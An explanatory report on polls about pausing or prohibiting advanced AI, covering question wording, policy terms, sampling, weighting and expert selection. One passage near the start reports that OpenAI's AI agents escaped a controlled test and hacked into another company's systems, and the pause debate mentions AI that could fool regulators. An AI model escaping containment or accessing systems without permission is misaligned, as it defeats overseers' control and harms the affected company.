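# Polling Experts and the Public on an AI Moratorium

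## What these polls ask and why their answers are combined

Since 2023, polling firms, news organisations and campaign groups have asked people whether companies should stop building more powerful AI, either temporarily or permanently. A moratorium, or pause, halts a defined kind of AI development until a set time or until a stated condition is met, while a permanent ban has no end date or condition. Pollsters publish the results as percentages, which then appear in newspapers, campaign material and arguments about what governments should do.

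The percentages do not obviously agree. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters. Offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that in summer 2025, 67% of US adults favoured a temporary pause. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which drew on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reports that in September 2026 Americans wanted AI to slow down and very few thought it should stop completely.

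Opinion probably did not swing against a pause between June and September, because the news in that period was more likely to increase support for one. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad.

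The likelier explanation is that the polls asked about different policies. CBS News asked about stopping AI altogether, while the AI Policy Institute asked about a ban on systems that do not exist yet, which would end once research proves them safe. Someone who wants to keep today's chatbots but hold back the next generation could consistently oppose the first and support the second. Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. When the Institute's respondents could choose mandatory safety standards instead, support for the ban fell to 21%. Other polls cited in this debate do not mention a halt. The Los Angeles Times, in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), reported that 64% of US adults think AI is developing "too fast", a view compatible with a pause, stricter rules, or no particular policy.

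### From a six-month pause to a conditional prohibition

The question entered public debate with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and the count later passed 31,000. Fortune's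 reporter also noticed that nobody had explained how the pause would be verified.

Pollsters now had a specific proposal to ask about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states could have a selfish reason to stop, cites polling in which about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause. Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed that statement, which contained no request for a pause.

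In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed up with a shorter and far more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, more than 134,000 by the Institute's count, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build the technology safely and keep it under control.

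Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Neither term has a fixed meaning. Roussel and colleagues say that superintelligence has no agreed definition and offer theirs as the least controversial. The Future of Life Institute used two definitions in one campaign. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the Statement that the Institute's website now dates to March 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The Statement's context note, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has "essentially all cognitive tasks" instead. A system that beats every human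 at mathematics, programming and law but is hopeless at teaching or negotiating may well fall under the prohibition on the first definition, but not on the second. Verasight asked its respondents about AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", which could describe AGI or superintelligence.

Supporters also disagree about what to call the policy. In this report, a halt that lasts until a condition is met counts as a moratorium. Hardin's headline uses "prohibition". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but merely a demand for adequate safety measures. A pollster could defend "ban", "moratorium" or "safety requirement" as a description of the same text, but the answers would probably depend on which term the poll used.

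Someone would have to decide whether the Statement's two conditions, agreement among scientists and public buy-in, have been met. The Statement does not specify who would decide, what threshold would apply, or which scientists and which country's public would count. A legislature or a panel of scientific academies could make the decision, and either would want survey figures.

The two conditions would need different surveys. The first depends on whether experts believe the development of superintelligence will be safe and controllable. An expert who thinks it will be safe but dreads it for other reasons still counts towards meeting that condition. The second depends on what the public will accept, so a person who is badly wrong about the engineering counts as much as anyone else. The signatories say the prohibition should not end before both conditions hold, but they don't promise to end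 it once they do. Since the prohibition would stay in place at least until someone shows that the conditions hold, the people with the most reason to commission a survey would be those who want to build superintelligence.

### What people want and what they judge best

A preference is what a respondent wants to happen, whatever the reasons. A best-estimate answer is a respondent's judgement of which policy would best serve a stated aim, such as lowering the chance of a catastrophe over the next fifty years. The two can conflict. An AI chip salesman might judge that a two-year halt would do most for human safety and still hope it never happens, because he needs the income. If a pollster asks whether he supports a pause, he has to guess which answer the pollster wants.

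Most polls on this subject ask whether respondents support or oppose a policy and leave them to guess its consequences. The answers therefore reflect both what people care about and what they expect to happen. CBS News attributes the low support for stopping AI to widespread beliefs that the United States must develop AI faster than China and that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Both beliefs are predictions, so a respondent who changed her mind about China might change her answer without any change in what she cares about.

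Roussel and colleagues give some idea of how much a serious best estimate would have to consider. They model two rival states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Whether a pause serves a state's interest depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure both are that anyone can build superintelligence at all. When the two are nearly level, both can end up racing in the model even though both expect the race to end in ruin. A respondent can wish for a worldwide pause without considering any of these factors, but she needs a view on most of them to judge whether her own government should adopt one.

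### Three reasons to run a poll

The simplest reason is democratic: to learn what people want. The technology could change everybody's life, so everybody's wishes have a claim, and each person counts once whether or not he can explain what a training run is. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made roughly this case when the Institute released a poll alongside the Statement. The developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, he said, and the Institute had. (It had asked Americans.)

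Another reason to combine many people's answers is to find out which policy is wise. The hope is that each respondent knows a little and that their mistakes cancel because they err in different directions. The marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic mathematics in 1785. If a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of 1,001 people independently has a 55% chance of picking the right one, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If each person's chance is 45% instead, the majority will be wrong just as often. And if all 1,001 took their view from the same article, their combined verdict is only about as reliable as one person's. Pollsters with this aim therefore have to consider what respondents know and where they learned it, which they could ignore if they only wanted to record people's wishes.

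Arguments about a moratorium already use pooled judgement, sometimes by stretching what the surveys measured. Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They defend this figure with surveys of AI researchers, including one of over 2,700 people in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. Turning that share of researchers into a probability of catastrophe requires further assumptions about how far above 10% their estimates go and what the other researchers believe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such studies face "significant model uncertainty".

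Campaigners also commission and collect polls to show legislators, journalists and other citizens that support exists. Even when the figures are accurate, the campaigner chooses the question and decides which result goes in the headline. A poll's funder may also fund the outlet that covers it. Transformer, for example, disclosed in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to its publisher.

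In the poll that came out with the Statement, 64% of US adults, in Hardin's summary, think that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Transformer breaks this figure down into 30% who thought that superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who thought that it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. If the figure is read as a record of what people want, a government that lets companies go ahead today is acting against the wishes of most adults. The figure also combines two groups that would disagree if such a system were proven safe, since the 30% would still oppose it.

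The same 64% can also be treated as evidence about whether waiting is wise policy, but its strength depends on how well informed the respondents were and how independently they formed their views. The percentage alone doesn't show either, so it doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that waiting is right.

Campaigners have cited these results without the qualifications. Public Citizen, a US advocacy group, describes the 64% as adults who would like an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, which does not quite fit anyone who answered "never". Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who backed unregulated development, so his figure would include any undecided respondents.

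### Three things called consensus

People who write about a moratorium use "consensus" to mean at least three different things, and the Statement's first condition changes a great deal depending on which meaning applies.

The weakest form of agreement is a majority, which can leave out almost half of the voters. In October 2026, UA.News reported in *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* that 52% of registered voters in a CNBC poll favoured pausing advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, while 32% preferred to continue so as not to fall behind China.

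Near-unanimity is much rarer. An AI Policy Institute poll came close, with 86% agreeing that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreeing. The question specified no mechanism or cost, which must have made it easier to agree.

The remaining sense is agreement that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it exists and knows that the others know. Common knowledge can be missing even when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that nine of the ten researchers at a lab think the next training run should wait, but each of the nine believes he is the only one, so the run goes ahead. A letter signed by all nine might well stop the run, even though it would change nobody's opinion of it. According to its context note, the Statement is meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A list of names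 can do that, but it doesn't show how many experts declined to sign or exactly what each signatory believes.

Hardin's press release conflates these senses when it describes "a growing global consensus" based on a signature list and a poll of one country. The choice of sense matters more for lifting the prohibition than anything else in the Statement's wording. If a majority of scientists is enough, the first condition could be met while a third of the field still expects disaster. If near-unanimity is required, a small group of dissenters can keep the prohibition in place for decades, whether or not they are right. People who fear catastrophe most will want the higher bar, while people who think lives will be lost because cures arrive late will want the lower one. No survey can settle which group is right.

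### The steps from question to published result

Anyone who runs such a poll makes a series of decisions, and the conflicting US results show how much each can affect the answers. The pollster first specifies the policy: which systems it covers, how long the halt lasts or what ends it, who imposes it, and whether respondents should report a wish or a judgement. The pollster then recruits respondents, who may be a random sample of the population, a list of AI researchers or, as with the AI Policy Institute, volunteers from online panels. The question also has to be worded. Before asking whether respondents supported the pause, Verasight told them that "some experts" had proposed it. The pollster also chooses the answer options, and replacing "no regulation" with "mandatory standards" cut support for the Institute's ban from 63% to 21%. Respondents may or may not get information or opposing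 arguments before they answer. Someone then aggregates the answers by counting a majority or, where the answers are numbers such as a length of time or a probability, by taking a mean or a median. Finally, the pollster publishes the results, with or without the full wording, and readers may revise their idea of what everyone else thinks and answer the next poll accordingly.

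## Specifying the policy and the kind of answer wanted

Anyone asked "Should AI be paused?" has to guess what would stop. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Her statement did not specify which systems count as advanced, whether Chinese companies would also have to stop, or when the pause would end. Polls can be just as hard to interpret. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% of US voters support a bill that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. That figure alone doesn't show how many would support either measure without the other.

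### The 2023 debate over what "pause" means

Specialists have the same trouble. In 2023 Ben West of the non-profit Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about large-scale risks. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes participants who all thought that AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but who could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible, or whether it would help.

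They did share a rough outline. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than, say, GPT-4, enforce the ban by monitoring chips, and refuse to export chips to countries that didn't join. They differed on the details, falling into four of five possible camps.

The camp for the six-month halt requested in the 2023 open letter was empty because the organisers could not find anyone to argue for it, even though many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought that the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the halt would not delay them. Hardware would also keep improving during the halt, and the companies could jump ahead all at once when it ended, a problem known as compute overhang. The most careful companies would obey the halt while the others caught up.

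Supporters of a "surgical" pause wanted to halt AI development just before someone builds a dangerous system, because safety researchers would then have the most advanced models to study. The pause would last as long as the lead over less careful rivals allowed. If the West were two years ahead of China, it would stop for slightly less than two years. David Manheim wanted a pause until governments had set up an agency to vet new frontier models, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which makes most sense for people who expect a capable enough AI to fool the regulators. Nora Belrose opposed any pause. She predicted that illegal labs would spring up, that the least cautious researchers would join labs in countries that had not stopped, and that the decision to lift the pause would become a culture war.

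If a pollster had asked this group whether AI should be paused, Manheim and Bensinger would both have said yes. But Manheim's pause would end once an agency was in place, and Bensinger would not trust that agency. A supporter of the surgical pause would have had to say no if "paused" meant "paused now", and the pollster would have counted him as a no along with Belrose. Manheim wrote afterwards that the terms had been misleading and that many opponents were against something the supporters had not proposed. He had also come to believe that the participants disagreed mostly about predictions and very little about values. People who expected developers to make AI safe opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists seemed willing to look at evidence that a particular system was safe.

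### The terms a question has to fix

A pollster can define a moratorium's scope by the computing power used to train a system, by what the system can do, or as all frontier work. Computing power is the easiest to check, and a company can estimate it before training starts. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing power would not pause AI, even if governments set it below the usual level, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A limit on capabilities would follow the danger more closely, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do before someone trains it. Covering all frontier work avoids both problems but extends the policy to research,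 so respondents would also have to consider what scientists may study and publish.

The question also has to say who would stop, whether one firm, one country or the whole world. 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, a news report from Kyrgyzstan, says that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, while OpenAI has proposed common standards for the industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think the next competitor would probably undo a joint US–Chinese halt in a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. AEI, a US think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warns that a one-country moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". People who share that worry can still favour a worldwide halt.

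People who support a pause can look like opponents if a poll asks about a different date from the one they favor. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Anyone who thinks Plan A is the best available policy should answer "no" to a poll about pausing this year.

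Respondents who agree on the date of a pause may still disagree about its length, and a badly chosen length can make a pause useless. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a government that wants to keep the danger from AI below a fixed ceiling without losing its lead. The danger falls during a pause as safety research accumulates, then rises again when companies resume and build stronger models. A pause therefore has to begin before the danger passes the ceiling, last long enough for the research to protect the later models as well, and finish before the lead runs out. In one worked example, even an immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months, but the lead allows only 12, so no pause of this kind works. Among the pauses the model covers, the best length is either zero or the whole lead. A six-month compromise between no pause and a twelve-month pause is never better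 than both, so averaging respondents' answers could be misleading.

The end of a pause needs to be specified in as much detail as its start. Finke grades seven ways to decide when to relax an agreement. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe, and companies could use the time to prepare to race. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be a more accurate condition but harder to verify. Governments could also wait for a period without AI accidents, but then anyone who wanted the restrictions to stay could cause an accident. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

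Respondents may not believe that a moratorium would end on schedule. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a permanent phase-out. The forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would scare off investors and make AI development very hard to restart. Respondents who agree might vote against a two-year pause because they think it would last for decades. Those who worry about compute overhang might also vote against it, but because they expect a sudden surge in development when it ends.

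Pollsters need to specify how a moratorium would be enforced, because enforcement could mean anything from a company's promise to an air strike on a data centre, and someone who supports the first may strongly oppose the second. They also need to specify what would happen without a pause, because respondents judge a ban against the alternatives presented with it, as they did in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

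### Stopping now or at a trigger

In the 2023 debate, supporters of some kind of pause disagreed about whether it should begin unconditionally or only after an AI system failed a safety test. A conditional pause would legally require a developer to stop once its system showed a specified dangerous ability. The trigger might be the ability to complete 80% of the steps needed for the system to copy itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. The developer could continue after giving enough evidence that the risk would not arise.

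Supporters of this plan argued that it would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. They also expected a later pause to last longer, because governments would be more willing to maintain it once the danger was visible. They thought the plan would be easier to pass, since no company would have to stop anything it was already doing and hardly anyone objects to the principle that people should not build a very dangerous machine.

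Supporters of an immediate limit replied that governments take years to negotiate a treaty, so the pause might be triggered before anyone could enforce it. They wanted a blanket ban on very large models until regulators were ready. They also doubted that anyone could write a clear test for too much risk. Their opponents answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" is also such a test, only a cruder one.

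Scher and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that developers can test a system only after training it. If it turns out to be dangerous, running it may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise argues that governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run such a system, and that avoiding the training would cost far less. Supporters of a conditional pause can answer by setting the trigger well below the level of real danger. But the lower they set it, the sooner it goes off, and a very cautious trigger is hard to tell apart from a pause that starts now.

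A pollster who asks about a conditional pause has to state the trigger, because some people think the warning signs have already appeared. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The question "Should companies stop if AI becomes dangerous?" would get a yes from Miotti's supporters, who think it already has, and from people who are sure it never will.

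### A draft agreement with the terms filled in

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Their draft treaty came out in November 2025, a month after the Statement on Superintelligence, and describes how governments could implement such a prohibition. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs.

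| Term | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Which systems | No new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from US and Chinese inspectors. Research that advances general AI is off limits or under supervision. |
| Who stops | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to all countries. Countries outside it get no AI chips. |
| When | As soon as the agreement enters into force. |
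| How long | No end date, with a review conference every three years. |
| What lifts it | No fixed test. The accompanying paper suggests several conditions. |
| Enforcement | Monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025), inspections at short notice, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice. The departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. |

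DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about four times as much computation to train as the 10²⁴ limit would allow. The research restrictions are meant to address how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹, which is too little even to require approval.

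Even this draft doesn't settle when the halt would end. The suggested conditions are a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse, but Scher and colleagues say that the details are still up for debate and that the halt could last for decades. They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can count on that being enough. Finke's version would let a signatory withdraw with only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data-centre construction so far, so that it could respond if a country outside the agreement was building a data centre. A respondent who wants to keep her country's options open might accept Finke's terms and reject the draft.

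A pollster can't read all fifteen articles to respondents, and a short summary will leave out terms that some respondents would care about. For example, "an international agreement to prevent dangerous superintelligence" leaves out the military strikes. Before the main survey, the pollster can show the summary to one small group and the summary plus one extra term to another. If the extra term changes many answers, the question should include it.

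### Four sincere answers from one person

Even when the policy is clear, respondents need to know what they are judging about it. For example, an engineer at an American AI company who believes the race could end in disaster can honestly give four different answers about a halt.

A pollster might ask, "Suppose every country obeyed a five-year halt to larger AI training runs. Would a global catastrophe before 2075 become more likely, less likely, or neither?" A respondent might answer "less likely" because she thinks researchers would have more time to make the technology safe.

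Her answer changes when she has to predict what others will do: "Given what you expect other countries to do, would a five-year halt in the United States alone make such a catastrophe more likely, less likely, or neither?" She says "more likely", because she expects a less careful Chinese company to take the lead. Her two answers are consistent. Roussel and colleagues discuss critics of a moratorium who make the same distinction, arguing that states could all be better off with a mutual halt even though each would still have a reason to break it.

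Both of these are best-estimate answers. A different kind of answer is needed for a question about voting, such as "If a referendum on a five-year halt in the United States took place next month, would you vote for it, vote against it, or stay at home?" She would vote for it, expecting it to lose but hoping that a close result will push Congress towards a treaty.

Her public position may differ again. If asked, "Would you sign an open letter, under your own name, in favour of a five-year halt in the United States?", she would say no, because her employer might see it. Public statements can also exaggerate agreement with a proposal. *Pause For Thought* describes the 2023 letter as a compromise that nobody really supported, which people signed to show support for various stronger or weaker positions. Signing it is therefore weak evidence that someone thought six months was the right length.

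"Do you support a pause?" could prompt any of the four answers, and two respondents with identical views may give different ones. A government that wants to know whether it could win a referendum should ask how people would vote. If it wants advice on whether to stop before China does, it needs the engineer's second answer, and her first would badly mislead it.

### Yes or no, a scale, a number or a condition

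A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and easy to report, and it suits a policy that legislators will either pass or reject. It shows how many people accept the proposal as written, but not what they would have preferred. People who reject a five-year halt may want no halt at all or a permanent ban. Without a "not sure" option, some people will also pick a side at random.

An ordered scale can separate some of these people. A pollster might offer no halt, up to one year, up to five years, more than five years, or a permanent ban, as forum polls often do. Such a scale works as long as the options differ only in length. The positions in the 2023 debate differ in other ways, because the surgical pause starts later than the others and Manheim's ends with an institution. It is also not obvious which is stricter. Matthew Barnett, another participant, pointed out that regulation had more or less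 ended the construction of nuclear plants for several decades, so a pause followed by regulation could hold AI back for longer than a total stop that soon collapsed.

Asking for a number, as in "How many years should the halt last?", gives more detail than a scale, which may group two years with four. But someone who wants the halt to last until AI is safe has no number to give, and may write 100 to show that she is serious. How much her answer affects the result then depends on whether the pollster reports a mean or a median.

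The number can also be a level of risk. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A pollster could ask respondents for the lowest chance of extinction that would justify a halt, and separately for their estimate of the actual chance. A yes-or-no poll would record the same "no" from someone who answers 10% and 5% as from someone who answers 50% and 5%. But the first person would support a halt if his estimate doubled, while the second person's estimate would have to rise tenfold.

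These answers still depend on what the respondent thinks a halt would achieve. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but puts the chance that humanity will be dead or in steep decline within a hundred years without AI at more than 50%. It therefore favors short, carefully designed pauses and warns of the danger of a permanent one. Pollsters would do better to ask how much a halt must reduce the total risk of catastrophe to justify its downsides, because a halt can reduce one danger and increase another.

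Conditional questions are the best way to find people like the engineer. The pollster asks whether the United States should stop if China also stops, and then whether it should stop if China does not. Answering "yes" to both suggests that China's decision matters little to the respondent. Answering "yes" and then "no" shows that she wants an agreement and opposes going first. The pollster still can't tell how likely she thinks it is that China will stop, so she might favour a joint halt but believe it won't happen. Each extra condition also doubles the number of combinations. Asking about China's decision, reliable inspections and a failed safety test produces eight, and few respondents will answer eight versions of one question carefully.

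### One question rewritten

Suppose a pollster wants to know whether people think a pause would make the world safer, and begins with "Should AI be paused?"

A question that names the systems covered might read, "Should companies stop training AI systems with more computing power than any released so far?" With this wording, respondents don't have to wonder whether they would lose the chatbot on their phone. Models could still improve through better algorithms, so an accurate headline would refer to larger training runs and avoid the phrase "AI pause".

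The pollster then adds the parties and the dates: "Should the United States and China both stop such training for five years from January 2028, unless they agree to extend the halt?" This removes the worry about stopping alone and tells respondents how the halt ends. They still don't know who would check, or what would happen otherwise. And "should" could mean that they like the idea, would vote for it or think it would work, so the pollster replaces it with a stated aim. The final version reads:

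"Suppose the United States and China agree that, from January 2028, nobody in either country may train an AI system using more computing power than was used to train any system released before then. Existing AI products stay available. Inspectors from both countries check large data centres. The halt ends after five years unless both governments extend it. Without the agreement, companies continue under current laws. If both countries comply, would the agreement raise, lower, or not change the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2075?"

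Respondents can also answer "not sure". Those who choose "less likely" then get a second question: "If China refused to sign and the United States adopted the same limit alone, would that make such a catastrophe more likely, less likely, or make no difference?" The engineer would answer "less likely" to the first question and "more likely" to the second.

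## Choosing respondents: the public, AI experts and signatories

The question about a limit on training runs would get different answers from a random sample of Americans, researchers who publish at an AI conference, and readers of a science website. A pollster therefore has to decide which group's answer she wants and then find people who represent that group. If she wants to know what a country would accept, the group is its adults or its voters, whom official statistics describe well. If she wants to know whether a halt would make a catastrophe less likely, she may prefer people who know something about AI, but nobody keeps a register of them.

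### Random samples and volunteer panels

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. A polling firm might draw 10,000 addresses at random from a postal list and invite one adult from each. Someone who shares a house with three other adults is a quarter as likely to be chosen as someone who lives alone, so the firm gives their answer four times the weight. Because the firm picked the addresses at random, it can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population.

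Many polls on AI use opt-in panels to avoid the cost of letters and interviewers. These panels are made up of people who volunteer to answer online surveys, usually for small rewards. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters within two days through Cint Exchange, a panel supplier. The chance that the survey would reach any particular voter is unknown.

Pollsters correct the mix of respondents by weighting their answers. Suppose 600 of a panel's 1,000 respondents have a degree, but only 40% of adults do. The pollster multiplies each graduate's answer by 0.67 (400 divided by 600) and everyone else's by 1.5 (600 divided by 400). If 50% of the graduates and 70% of the others support a pause, overall support is 58% before weighting and 62% after. The AI Policy Institute weighted its respondents by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gave less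 weight to people who failed attention checks, which are questions used to identify respondents who click without reading.

Weighting works only if the panel members in each group think like the people in that group who never joined. A seventy-year-old who fills in online surveys for gift cards is probably more at ease with computers than most people his age, and weighting by age makes his answers count for more without correcting for that difference. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat a set of the institute's questions, and the results were close, which offers some reassurance. But YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so the comparison would not reveal an error that all volunteer panels share.

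Probability samples have a similar problem, because most people throw away the letter or hang up. If only 5% of the chosen adults reply, the respondents have largely selected themselves, and the firm has to weight their answers too. The remaining advantage is that nobody in the sample had to go looking for surveys.

### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error describes how far a poll is likely to miss the true figure through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin for a result near 50% is

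1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

where n is the number of respondents. With 1,007 respondents, this comes to about ±3.1 percentage points. If half the population supported a pause and a pollster drew 100 such samples, about 95 of them would put support between 46.9% and 53.1%. To halve the margin, she would need four times as many respondents.

The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,007 people and reported a margin of error of ±4.2 points. A simple random sample of about 544 people would have the same margin, since (1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.042)² ≈ 544.

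Weighting probably explains the loss. When some respondents count for much more than others, a few unusual people with large weights can shift the result. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a common approximation for this effect, which squares the sum of the weights and divides the result by the sum of the squared weights. In the example with too many graduates, the 1,000 respondents are equivalent to about 857 equally weighted ones. The Institute adjusted for five characteristics as well as attention checks, so its weights were presumably much more uneven.

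None of this casts doubt on a result as lopsided as the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation, but it matters for smaller groups. Some age bands in the survey have only about 200 respondents. If they lose precision at the same rate, a figure for one of them has a margin of error of about ±9 points.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so strictly it does not apply to an opt-in panel. A pollster who reports a margin for such a panel is assuming that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. The margin also leaves out errors that would remain even if she interviewed the entire panel, such as those caused by a leading question or by a type of person missing from the panel.

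### When respondents choose themselves

In 2025 the science news site Live Science asked its readers whether AI development should stop. Of the 1,787 who voted, 46% wanted to stop now and 30% wanted a delay. The formula would give these figures a margin of ±2.3 points, smaller than the AI Policy Institute's, but that margin would be meaningless here because the voters were people who read a science site, opened an article about AI and chose to vote.

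A difference in enthusiasm can produce a large error. If a quarter of the site's readers wanted to stop immediately, but they were two and a half times as likely to vote as everyone else, the poll would show about 45% for stopping. With a hundred times as many voters, the margin of error would shrink to about ±0.2 points, but the poll would still show about 45%. Weighting by age or education would not help much, because the site would have to weight by opinion about AI, which is what it was trying to measure.

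This is less of a problem with an opt-in panel. Its members volunteered to answer surveys in general, and most joined before anyone asked them about AI. They may still differ from the wider public, but their views on a moratorium are less likely to be unusual.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much a self-selected group can differ from a broader one. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members gave an average estimate of 50.5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to take the risk seriously already. Some of the gap has other causes, since the Harvard audience answered more than two years later,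 chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw slightly different wording.

The Live Science poll is still evidence that about 820 readers wanted AI development to stop. A campaign looking for volunteers might find that useful, but a legislator can't use the poll to estimate what proportion of the public agrees.

### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can largely determine a poll's result. Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences are the easiest to find, because their names and often their email addresses are public. They know how to build AI systems, but few have studied arms-control treaties. Employees of the leading AI companies have seen the newest models, but their jobs depend on building the next ones. Safety researchers have thought hardest about the dangers, and many chose the work because they were already worried. Forecasters have a record that others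 can check, but usually no special knowledge of AI.

These groups disagree even when they answer the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 study that asked several of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. It was 3% among AI specialists and 4.75% among people who study threats to humanity in general.

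Researchers in the same field can also hold different views depending on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems would set off explosive growth by automating AI research. The company researchers may have learned something from models that outsiders haven't seen, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. A survey of opinions can't distinguish between these explanations.

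Entry requirements can exclude people who hold a particular view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and learn between rounds how the others answered. Of its 272 experts, 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced at least three substantial works on the subject. Those requirements are sensible for ranking risks, but an engineer who thinks the risks are imaginary is unlikely to have spent two years on them, so a similar panel would be a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole think about a moratorium. Frontier AI companies employed only 4% of the experts who named a type of employer, and only 8% of those who gave a region were in Asia. A panel like that would have little first-hand knowledge of how a Chinese lab might respond to a treaty.

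Conference authors, safety researchers and company scientists could each claim to be the scientists whose agreement the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

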